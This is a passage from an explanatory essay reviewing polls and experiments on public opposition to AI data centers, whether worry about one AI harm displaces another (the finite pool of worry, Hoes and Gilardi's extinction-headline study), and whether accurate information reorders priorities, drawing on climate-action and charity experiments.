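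People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and data centers were less popular than nuclear plants. Their willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether they expected it to benefit their town, and they expected the least local benefit from data centers. When they wrote down their thoughts, one in three mentioned jobs for a warehouse, always favorably. Only 15% mentioned jobs for a data center, and a fifth of those were skeptical. People also judged data center developers the most likely to break promises and harm the community to get ahead. In *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026), researcher Maura Austin says she thinks people are directing a broader resistance at these projects.

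The experiment compared facilities and did not test corrections. Random assignment makes the ranking trustworthy, within the limits of about 200 people per facility, but it does not show what caused the ranking, because warehouses and data centers differ in jobs, noise, electricity, water and their connection to AI. The link between expected benefits and acceptance is a correlation, and people may expect less from data centers because they already dislike them.

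Masley argues the opposite, that people oppose data centers because years of news stories have convinced them that the buildings drain local water and power. He notes that Americans mostly like Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and don't much object to Amazon's warehouses, an obvious target for anyone who wanted to punish a technology company. When Gallup asked opponents of data centers in May 2026 for their reasons in their own words, at most 27% mentioned AI. Masley admits that his explanation suits him, since he writes about those water and power claims.

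Recent polls offer some support for each side. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to a local data center rose by 12 points in four months, to 61%, while the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country stayed at 39%. That favors Masley, because a steady opinion of AI cannot by itself explain a rapid change in opposition to data centers. But Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), based on polls by a consulting group, found that people who think AI is bad for society are far more opposed to data centers than others are, and that this gap is much wider than for other kinds of construction.

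These findings are compatible. Dislike of AI could determine who readily believes bad news about data centers, while the amount of bad news determines how many people oppose them in a given month. Public First also found that between January and July 2026, support for data centers fell and more Americans came to see them as a drain on resources. That belief may have reduced support, or people who had turned against data centers may have become more willing to believe negative claims about them.

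Accurate information about water and electricity should noticeably reduce opposition if Masley is right, and do little if the Virginia researchers are right. An experiment could test this by correcting a false claim and measuring whether belief in it and opposition to data centers change. Masley describes a suitable claim, that data centers have raised electricity bills by 267%. The number came from the wholesale price at one point on the grid in New York, near a nuclear plant that had closed, but some news reports and politicians presented it as a rise in household bills. None of the data center studies described here ran that kind of experiment. According to *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, researchers still lack strong empirical evidence about why communities oppose data centers.

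### Electricity prices and quality of life

The Harvard and MIT poll comes closest to estimating how much beliefs about electricity prices matter. In November 2025, the researchers asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support a large facility nearby and how they expected it to affect electricity prices, pollution, the local economy, long-term jobs and quality of life. The Salata Institute, Harvard's climate institute, published the results in *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

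Two-thirds of the respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices, and 8% expected it to lower them. Those who expected lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one. That gap shrank by about half when the researchers accounted for the other four beliefs. The institute reported that perceived quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, while Axios reported that it was twice as important as electricity prices.

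If the remaining difference of about 18 points is the effect of the belief, a correction that convinces one person in five that prices will fall rather than rise would increase support by 0.2 × 18, or 3.6 points. An experiment the size of Caltech's would probably not detect an increase that small. The 18-point figure is also uncertain, because only about 80 people in the sample expected lower prices.

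The importance of quality of life is hard to interpret. Someone who opposes a data center for any reason is likely to say it would make life in the area worse, so the question may partly measure the opposition it is supposed to explain. Higher electricity bills also make life worse, so controlling for quality of life removes part of any real effect of electricity prices and makes them look less important than they are.

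Resource use ranked first in other surveys. In March 2026, Clark and colleagues asked 2,187 people for their biggest environmental concern about data centers, and more than 45% chose electricity use while 27% chose water. In Public First's survey, water use mattered most when people chose which kind of data center to build, ahead of permanent jobs. These questions covered a narrower set of concerns than the Harvard and MIT poll did, so someone whose biggest environmental worry is water may still oppose a project mainly for another reason.

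Accurate information could also increase opposition to data centers. Nearly two-thirds of respondents in the Harvard and MIT poll expected a data center to create long-term jobs, but data centers generally employ few permanent staff for their size. People who learned this might become less supportive.

### Fears about jobs

Rainey's poll also tested three replies to the fear that AI will destroy jobs. Of the voters polled, 60% believed it would, while 19% thought it would create them. They were told in turn that AI will create new work such as building data centers, that unemployment has stayed around 4%, and that 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. The center reported that these arguments reduced the margin slightly but did "not break through".

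The replies could hardly have worked as corrections, because the belief is a forecast and none of them contradicts it. Unemployment of 4% in 2026 is compatible with heavy job losses in 2030. The 1940 comparison shows that economies have replaced lost jobs over eight decades, which may not reassure someone who needs a job next year. And 14% of the voters said they knew somebody who had lost a job to AI, which a national statistic does not disprove.

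The poll asked voters, before and after its questions about jobs, whether AI's risks concerned them more than its opportunities excited them. The share who were more concerned rose from 57% to 59%. A change that small could be chance, but it gives no sign that the replies reassured voters. Asking the same question twice also measures a change in opinion more directly than asking people whether a message moved them.

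Before ChatGPT existed, the political scientist Baobao Zhang tested the opposite kind of correction in *No Rage Against the Machines*. She started from the premise that American workers underestimate how much automation threatens their jobs. In three survey experiments, she told workers about automation's present and expected effects on employment. They became more convinced that it threatens American jobs, but their preferences on welfare, immigration and trade did not change.

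Zhang's result matches those of the immigration experiments, although her information made a danger look larger and theirs made a number look smaller. The workers had little reason to connect the new belief with those policies, since a person can accept that machines will take jobs and still think that welfare is too generous or that imports are the more urgent problem. The closest thing to an exception in the research on AI is the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, where the policy question was about the same harm as the message.

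## Whether worry about one AI harm displaces worry about another

The experiments described so far tested whether a fact about one harm changes opinions of that harm or of related policies. Commentators on AI often claim something different, that worry about one harm reduces worry about another. If Maria's worry about water rose from 5 to 8 and this made her worry about fraud fall from 8 to 6, worry about water would have displaced worry about fraud. Some critics think that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does, while others think that small, concrete harms such as water use distract people from much larger ones.

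*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, argued against talk of extinction. The British House of Lords similarly warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

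Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this criticism into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
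4. Politicians focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.

The second premise is that anything with these four effects distracts from the harms AI does now. None of the effects is a change in how much the public worries, so the argument could be right about companies and legislatures even if public worry stays the same.

The opposite complaint usually concerns water. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that the anger of young people, progressive activists and AI ethics advocates has focused more on water than on copyright or labor practices. The writer Yascha Mounk published an interview with Masley titled *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (2026), and Independent Australia ran an article headlined *AI data centre boom masks a far greater threat*. On this view, people who argue about water overlook dangers such as concentration of power, which was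 the second most common choice when Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their top concerns. But observing that people talk a lot about water does not show what they would otherwise talk about.

### The finite pool of worry

If people have a limited capacity for worry, as the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds, worry about one AI harm would normally displace worry about another. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the hypothesis in the 1990s to explain why concern for the environment rises and falls. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) used it to warn climate campaigners that frightening people about global warming might make them worry less about other dangers.

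Her most detailed evidence came from Argentine farmers, who made the same crop decisions in two scenarios and rated four worries from 0 to 10: politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. When the second scenario added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season, worry about climate rose and worry about politics fell, although nothing about Argentine politics had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

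The farmers may have been judging what mattered to the decision in front of them. If a drought is likely to ruin the harvest, next year's taxes matter less to the choice of crop, and a farmer could rate taxes lower while remaining just as angry with the government. Weber also doesn't describe a group that went through both scenarios without the forecast, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice.

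Weber's other example is that Americans seemed to worry less about the environment and civil liberties after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, but no one can know how much they would have worried without the attacks.

### What happened to climate worry during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a better test because it quickly created a large new worry. If people have a finite pool of worry, their worry about climate change should have fallen in 2020.

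In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into a strict lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change is showed no detectable change. Ratings of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% said climate change and 33% said COVID-19.

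Those 14 months also included the Australian wildfires and large climate protests, which may have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. The questions also measured how serious people thought climate change was, not how much they worried about it. Someone who worried only about the virus could still have thought climate change was as serious as ever.

What people wrote online changed much more. Evensen and colleagues examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total in that period. Even if all of them were additional tweets, they would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143%, so people must have tweeted less about climate relative to other topics.

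Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, whose hypothesis the study tested, was a co-author.

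*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), an early poster about the project, draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person became more worried about COVID-19, they also tended to become more worried about climate change. The team attributes this to worry spreading from one threat to others, but the data can't rule out another cause, such as a job loss that makes someone more anxious about everything at once.

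The main evidence for the original hypothesis comes from tweets. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) found that on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. A later analysis of nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found the same pattern after accounting for media coverage, natural disasters and the 2020 election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

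Tweets about climate change can become less fearful without anyone worrying less, because the mix of people tweeting can change. Suppose that on a normal day environmental groups post 60 matter-of-fact tweets about climate and worried individuals post 40 fearful ones. If half of those individuals tweet about the virus instead during a surge of COVID-19, the fearful share falls from 40% to 25% (20 of 80 tweets). The headline of Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) therefore goes beyond the data. Surveys that ask the same people twice are better evidence about worry, and they mostly show that it did not decline.

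### Headlines about extinction

Worry might spread more easily between AI harms than between climate change and a virus, because AI harms share a cause. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people take AI's present harms less seriously. They ran three online experiments in 2024 and published their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

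Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality.

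Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this "capability" question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

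The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value accounts for the project's 69 hypotheses. If none of them had been true, about three or four would still have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
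| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
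| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings of immediate harms mostly rose a little or stayed the same, except for a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance at the 5% level after adjustment. That drop fits the distraction claim, but someone who has just read about the end of humanity may also rate the impact of a biased hiring tool lower by comparison, without caring less about it.

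The third experiment was larger and did not repeat the drop. It estimated a change of +0.11 points on the ten-point scale, and the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points. A fall of more than about 0.2 points is therefore unlikely, and the same holds for its other ten-point ratings of immediate harms. If reading about extinction distracts people from present harms in this setting, the effect is small.

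Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. They rated the impact of both kinds about the same. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as greater concern about immediate harms, but none of the three questions measured worry. A person can think a deepfake is far more likely than extinction and still worry more about extinction.

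Ratings are also limited because they can all rise together. In the first experiment, the capability rating rose by 0.18 points for immediate risks and by 0.28 for existential risks, so the gap between them narrowed by 0.10. In the third experiment, the gap on the same scale narrowed by 0.13. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they show how one harm's rating can fall relative to another's without dropping itself. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two experiments, but their published test of the distraction claim uses the ratings.

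The article also does not test the complaint about water. One group read only about immediate harms, so the data could show whether those headlines made people take extinction less seriously, but the article reports no such test. Even that test would reveal little about water, because the immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are mainly bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes was more careful than the article's title when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not necessarily make people less alert to present ones.

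### Sixteen worries that rise together

A survey by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked directly about concern and covered a wider range of harms. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 possible AI harms from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), according to Travis M.'s *Study Report*. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, then surveillance and control by authoritarian governments. Job losses ranked fourth and superintelligence 13th. The suffering of AI systems ranked last and was the only item with an average below "somewhat concerned".

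The survey's list did not include water, energy or the effects of data centers on their neighbors. Travis M. notes that these became more prominent while the survey was under way. The survey therefore can't show where water would have ranked, or whether people who worry about water worry less about superintelligence.

It does show that worries about AI tend to go together. Every pair of concerns had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.48. A strict version of the finite pool predicts something quite different. Suppose that everyone has the same total amount of worry, *k* harms share it, and ratings of each harm vary by the same amount, *s*². The total never varies, so its variance must be zero:

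*k* × *s*² + *k* × (*k* − 1) × *r* × *s*² = 0

The average correlation *r* must then be −1 ÷ (*k* − 1). With 16 harms that is −0.07, whereas the survey found 0.48.

According to the survey report, a single underlying factor accounts for about half of the variation in the answers. This is nearly the same finding as the correlation between concerns. If every pair of the 16 concerns correlated at exactly 0.48, the main factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation.

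The positive correlations rule out everyone having the same fixed amount of worry, but each person's worry could still be limited. Suppose Maria has 40 points of worry to spread over the 16 harms and Ray has 20. Maria will rate most harms higher than Ray does, which produces positive correlations across people even if each of them has to take a point from one harm to give it to another. Some people also choose high numbers on any scale, which has the same effect. Only changes within the same person can test for a trade-off, and in the pandemic surveys people's worries tended to rise and fall together.

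Half of the participants read a sentence defining each harm, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the longer descriptions covered all 16 harms, this comparison could not show whether a vivid account of one harm reduces concern about another.

### News, legislatures and campaigns

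Attention has limits that worry may not have. A person can worry about fraud and extinction on the same day, but a committee that discusses data centers all afternoon can't also discuss voice cloning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction about Hoes and Gilardi's result. The result counts against a simple version of the claim that worrying about one harm distracts individuals from another, but it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

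Data on what people share online support the idea that attention is limited. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted links that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of links about climate change fell by 80% as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, then dropped again.

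Attention to one threat can also increase attention to another. Sisco and colleagues found that tweets and news about terrorism became less common as attention shifted to COVID-19, but those about the economy and unemployment became more common, presumably because the virus was closing businesses. Covering a proposed data center might likewise lead reporters to write about the company behind it, and then about jobs or surveillance.

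Whether attention to one AI harm displaces attention to another depends on whether total attention to AI grows. Suppose a local newspaper runs ten stories about AI a month, three on data centers and seven on other harms. A campaign against a data center raises the three to eight. If the paper keeps to ten stories, two are left for the other harms. If it expands to 16, the other harms get eight, one more than before, although their share falls from 70% to 50%. A researcher who measured only shares would report displacement in both cases.

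Search data suggest that a concrete harm can increase total concern about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after well-known scientists and executives warned of it in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The report, which aims to mobilize the public, concludes that everyday concerns can create demand for laws that also reduce larger risks. The timing fits this argument, but it is a single episode, and the searches don't show which laws people wanted.

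The evidence on governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held days later, three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers and one concerned harms to society. The organizers said that other international bodies were already dealing with the more immediate harms. If so, governments had divided the work, but a critic could reply that a summit attracts more ministers and reporters than a standing committee does.

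Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction caused the effects critics attribute to it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the increase in fear. They add that the extra money need not distract from present harms, since it could also pay for work on them. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, so he has a stake in the answer. Still, the ChatGPT explanation is plausible, and the critics have not ruled it out.

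### The ballot measures of November 2026

Data centers are the clearest case of a concrete harm reaching the political agenda. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

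Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five places, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centers outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the state's US Senate race, made data centers central to his campaign and called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before the election, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers.

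The measures show that a concrete harm can take up space on ballots and in campaigns, but not that it displaced other AI harms. A town can refuse a building permit, but it has little power over deepfakes or over how a company in California trains its models. Local ballots would probably have contained few measures on those harms even if nobody had cared about data centers.

The votes also did not require anyone to choose between harms. A resident of Piqua could vote for the ban and still think job losses were the more serious problem, since supporting the ban did not mean giving up any action on jobs. The 41 measures came from places where somebody had already organized a campaign or a council had taken up the issue, so they are a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the country.

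The data center votes may not have been mainly about AI. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes anger over utility bills and pollution, and describes a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years. If residents would have opposed a steelworks with the same power demand, their votes took attention from other local disputes rather than from other AI harms.

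Water use seems to have added to companies' problems rather than replaced an existing one. Axios reported in June 2026 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had each begun new efforts to justify their water use, after spending much of the previous year defending their demand for electricity.

Displacement might still come later, through people's actions rather than their worries. Alongside the finite pool, Weber described a "single action bias", in which people who take one step against a danger rarely take another, perhaps because the first step relieves their worry. Farmers who feared climate change in the early 1990s tended to change how they farmed, change how they sold their crops, or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one. Residents of a town that has banned data centers might similarly feel that they have dealt with AI. But the farmers may have had good reasons to stop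 at one step, since a farmer who irrigates has less need of drought insurance. Banning data centers doesn't similarly reduce the need for protection against voice-cloning fraud.

A data center ban could even help people whose main fear is something else. AI companies need data centers to train and run their models, so someone who wants to slow AI down because they fear losing control of it may vote for the same ban as a neighbor worried about electricity bills.

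To detect displacement, researchers would have to compare towns that voted on data centers with similar towns that did not, before and after the campaign. Suppose that council discussions of other AI issues, such as police use of facial recognition, fell from four a year to three in the towns that voted and rose from four to six in the towns that did not. The campaign would then appear to have led to three fewer discussions a year than there would otherwise have been, although counting only the towns that voted would show a drop of one.

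## Whether accurate information reorders priorities

Accurate information about one harm could reorder a person's priorities even if it doesn't make them worry more about any other. If they learn that the harm at the top of their list is smaller than they thought, the next one can take its place. Whether this happens depends on how large the correction is and how much a harm's size matters to them.

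### Three people and one correction

Suppose that concern about a harm is its estimated size, from 0 to 10, multiplied by a weight from 0 to 1:

concern = estimated size × weight

The weight stands for everything a person cares about besides size, such as who suffers, whether they chose the risk and whether the government ought to prevent it. Similarly, ISO 31000, a risk management standard that Saeri and colleagues cite, advises organizations to rank risks by impact and likelihood and to divide their effort accordingly.

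Maria, Ray and Leo all rate the size of AI's water use at 9 and voice-cloning fraud at 7. After reading an accurate report, they lower their estimate for water use to 3.

| Person | Weight (water, fraud) | Concern about water | Concern about fraud | First priority | Total concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.5, 0.9 | 4.5 → 1.5 | 6.3 | Fraud → fraud | 10.8 → 7.8 |
| Ray | 0.9, 0.3 | 8.1 → 2.7 | 2.1 | Water → water | 10.2 → 4.8 |
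| Leo | 0.6, 0.6 | 5.4 → 1.8 | 4.2 | Water → fraud | 9.6 → 6.0 |

Only Leo's order changes. The report cuts the estimate for water to a third, which moves fraud ahead of water only for people who were more concerned about water than fraud, but less than three times as concerned. Ray was nearly four times as concerned about water because he depends on a well, and Maria already put fraud first.

Nobody in the table became more concerned about fraud. But if a pollster asked Leo to divide $100 in proportion to his concern, fraud's share would rise from $44 to $70, and the pollster might wrongly conclude that fraud now worried him more.

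By this formula, correcting the claim that a chatbot reply uses a bottle of water, which is at least 17 times too high, would move water out of first place on almost any list that ranked it there. Concern is unlikely to scale this way, since someone who believes the bottle claim is probably not 17 times as worried as someone who thinks a reply uses two tablespoons.

### How much size counts

A large American survey suggests that the perceived size of a risk matters little when people set priorities. Friedman (2018), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, showed 3,000 adults pairs drawn from 100 life-threatening risks. The questions asked which risk had killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to its victims, which the federal government had more responsibility for reducing, and which it should spend more money on. A risk's score on each question was the share of comparisons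 it won.

People knew the relative dangers fairly well. They picked the deadlier risk 72% of the time, and perceived deaths correlated with actual deaths at 0.82. But they based their spending priorities on other considerations. They ranked terrorism third in priority, though only 51st in perceived deaths, close to bicycle accidents and tornadoes. They also ranked it second for both unfairness and the government's responsibility.

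Friedman then used regression to predict each risk's priority from its other scores. The coefficient was 0.41 for unfairness and 0.34 for responsibility. For perceived harm it was only 0.11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). These figures imply that if a risk went from winning 80% of the comparisons about harm to winning 20%, with its other scores unchanged, it would win only about 7 percentage points fewer of the comparisons about spending. In terms of the example, people's priorities differ from the death toll mainly because of the weights.

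The 0.11 may understate how much a risk's size matters, because the regression also included how much each risk worried people. If people prioritize a deadly risk because it worries them, the regression attributes that effect to worry. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* found signs of a similar chain in questionnaires from 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts. How much people wanted action depended largely on how worried they were, which depended largely on how probable they thought the risk was. If that is right, correcting a probability could change a priority. Both studies are correlational, so neither shows what a correction would do.

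People may also be less accurate about AI harms than about the risks in Friedman's survey, which would leave more to correct. Friedman attributes people's accuracy partly to experience, since nearly everyone knows more victims of car accidents than of terrorism. Hardly anyone can judge a data center's water use from experience. The survey also excluded purely economic dangers, such as losing a job.

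### Choosing among climate actions

Climate researchers have tested reordering more directly, although their participants chose among actions rather than harms. In *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 3,895 Americans to rate from 0 to 100 how far they could commit to each of 26 actions. Of these, 21 were personal, such as recycling or taking one less transatlantic flight, and five were collective, such as voting for candidates who favor climate action.

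One randomly chosen group guessed how each personal action ranked by the emissions it saves, and then saw its actual rank. Another group saw only the actual ranks. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then rated their commitments again.

Those who guessed put efficient appliances and recycling far too high, and skipping a long flight or not getting a dog far too low. Learning the true order shifted people's commitments toward the actions that save more, but only slightly. Compared with the control group, people who had guessed became 1.3 points out of 100 more committed to actions they had underestimated, and 1.3 points less committed to those they had overestimated.

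A week later, people who had learned the true order still judged the actions more accurately, but their commitments overall no longer matched the actions' effects any better than the control group's did. Only the increase in commitment to underestimated actions was still detectable.

The information also weakened people's commitment to the five collective actions, which fell by 2.1 points among those who only saw the true order and by 2.7 among those who guessed first, compared with 0.9 in the control group. The researchers had told people nothing about these actions, because nobody has reliable estimates of the emissions they save. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* cites an analysis in which a single vote in a Canadian election could do more than 20 times as much as skipping a long flight. If that is even roughly right, accurate information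 about 21 other actions made people less willing to take some of the most useful ones.

The experiment can't show why, but people may have taken the list to contain everything that mattered. A fact sheet about AI that ranked water use, accidents and fraud by their measured size could have the same effect. It would have to leave out loss of control over AI, which nobody can measure, and readers might conclude that loss of control isn't serious.

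In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) used conversation instead of a list to inform people. They assigned 1,201 Americans who were already alarmed about climate change to four groups of about 300. One group talked with a chatbot that had emissions data and details of the person's life, so that it would not, for example, recommend a heat pump to a tenant. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, searched the web or did nothing. Everyone then ranked 14 actions by their effect on emissions and said which they intended to take.

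The specialized chatbot improved the rankings slightly. People who had used it misplaced each action by 4.01 places on average, compared with 4.26 for people who had done nothing. Ranking the 14 actions at random would misplace each by about 4.6 places on average, so both groups did only a little better than guessing. The chatbot's advantage over a web search (4.18) could be due to chance.

Intentions to take the most effective actions averaged 3.56 on a five-point scale among people who had used the specialized chatbot and 3.40 among those who had done nothing. The gap was just short of statistical significance after adjusting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.051), and better rankings did not explain it. The chatbot had instructions to encourage effective and feasible actions, and this encouragement may have had more effect than the facts. Support for climate policies was the same in every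 group, though at about 85 out of 100 it had little room to rise. Willingness to take collective action did not fall as it had in the earlier experiment, perhaps because these participants were more committed to begin with.

All of these results concern what people said they would do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries and included a task in which participants worked to have trees planted. The most successful approach raised support for climate policies by 2.6%. None of the 11 got people to do more of the task, and several got them to do less.

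### Choosing among charities

Experiments on charity have produced larger changes, but only under some conditions. Most donors think that the best charities for the world's poorest people do about one and a half times as much good per dollar as an average one, while the median expert's estimate is 100 times. Three experiments in *Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* tested the effect of telling donors the expert figure.

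The largest effect came from an experiment in which 236 Americans had $100 to give to one of five charities. They knew that one of the five was among the most effective, and they could spend $50 of the money to find out which. Sixty percent of those who had read that the best charities were 100 times as effective as average ones paid to find out, compared with 15% of those who had read that the best were 1.5 times as effective.

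That was a sensible response to the numbers. Count a dollar to an average charity as one unit of good.

| Best charity is ... | Pay $50, give $50 to the best | Pick one of the five at random, give $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as effective | 50 × 1.5 = 75 units | 100 × (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 110 units |
| 100 times as effective | 50 × 100 = 5,000 units | 100 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1) = 2,080 units |

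The same fact had much less effect when people could split their money. In another experiment, 515 people divided $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. Those who had read that the better charity was 1.5 times as effective gave it $65, and those who had read that it was 100 times as effective gave it $70, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups had believed what they read, since when the researchers asked them later, the median answer in each group matched the figure it had seen.

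In a third experiment, with 335 people, the figure of 100 did not affect giving on its own, but it did when the text added that most people think the figure is only 1.5. People who read both numbers gave the better charity $64, compared with $43 for people who read that the true figure was 1.5. The researchers suggest that most people have no definite belief about the difference until somebody asks, so 100 doesn't surprise them unless they also see the lower figure. The extra sentence may also have hinted at what the researchers hoped to see. Even people who read both numbers gave more than a third of their money to the charity they knew to be far less effective.

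Most people have probably never estimated a chatbot's water use either. If the charity result applies here, a correction that states only the accurate figure may have less effect than one that also states the common mistake.

### Why harms are harder to reorder than actions

People who compare climate actions or charities usually already have a goal, and accurate information helps them reach it. Someone who wants to cut emissions can do so more effectively once she learns that a flight matters more than a year of recycling. Ranking AI harms, however, means choosing the goal itself. A person can know exactly how many people lose money to cloned voices and how many lose jobs to software, but she can't determine from those numbers alone which loss is worse.

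Climate actions can also be compared in tons of carbon, and charities in lives saved per dollar. AI harms have no such unit, and experts struggle to construct one, so it is hard to say what order accurate information should put them in. Saeri and colleagues gave their panel a severity scale that put the global collapse of democracy at the same level as a million deaths, and they acknowledge that the two may not be equivalent. The order can also depend on the measure. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers had the same average severity, but the panel gave the first a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and the second 16.6%.

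How researchers present the options also matters. Caviola et al. (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, found that people base their donations on cost-effectiveness when they see two charities side by side. When cost-effectiveness is hard to judge, they rely on something easier, such as administrative spending. The climate experiments likewise placed actions on a single scale. Vlasceanu, who led them, told Stanford that her team compared actions with each other because nobody understands tons of carbon. News about AI seldom compares harms this way. For example, it reports a data center's water use in gallons and fraud losses in dollars.

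People may also hold opinions about AI harms more firmly than opinions about charities. Many have taken sides on a data center or on automation, while few have argued with their relatives about how much charities differ. Correcting the facts often doesn't change people's opinions on issues where they have taken sides.

A more encouraging result from the climate research is that, in the control group, perceived effectiveness predicted commitment to collective actions such as voting better than perceived ease did. For personal actions, perceived ease was by far the better predictor. Most remedies for AI harms are collective, so information about which laws would work could matter more than information about which harms are largest. This is a guess based on correlations in answers about the climate.

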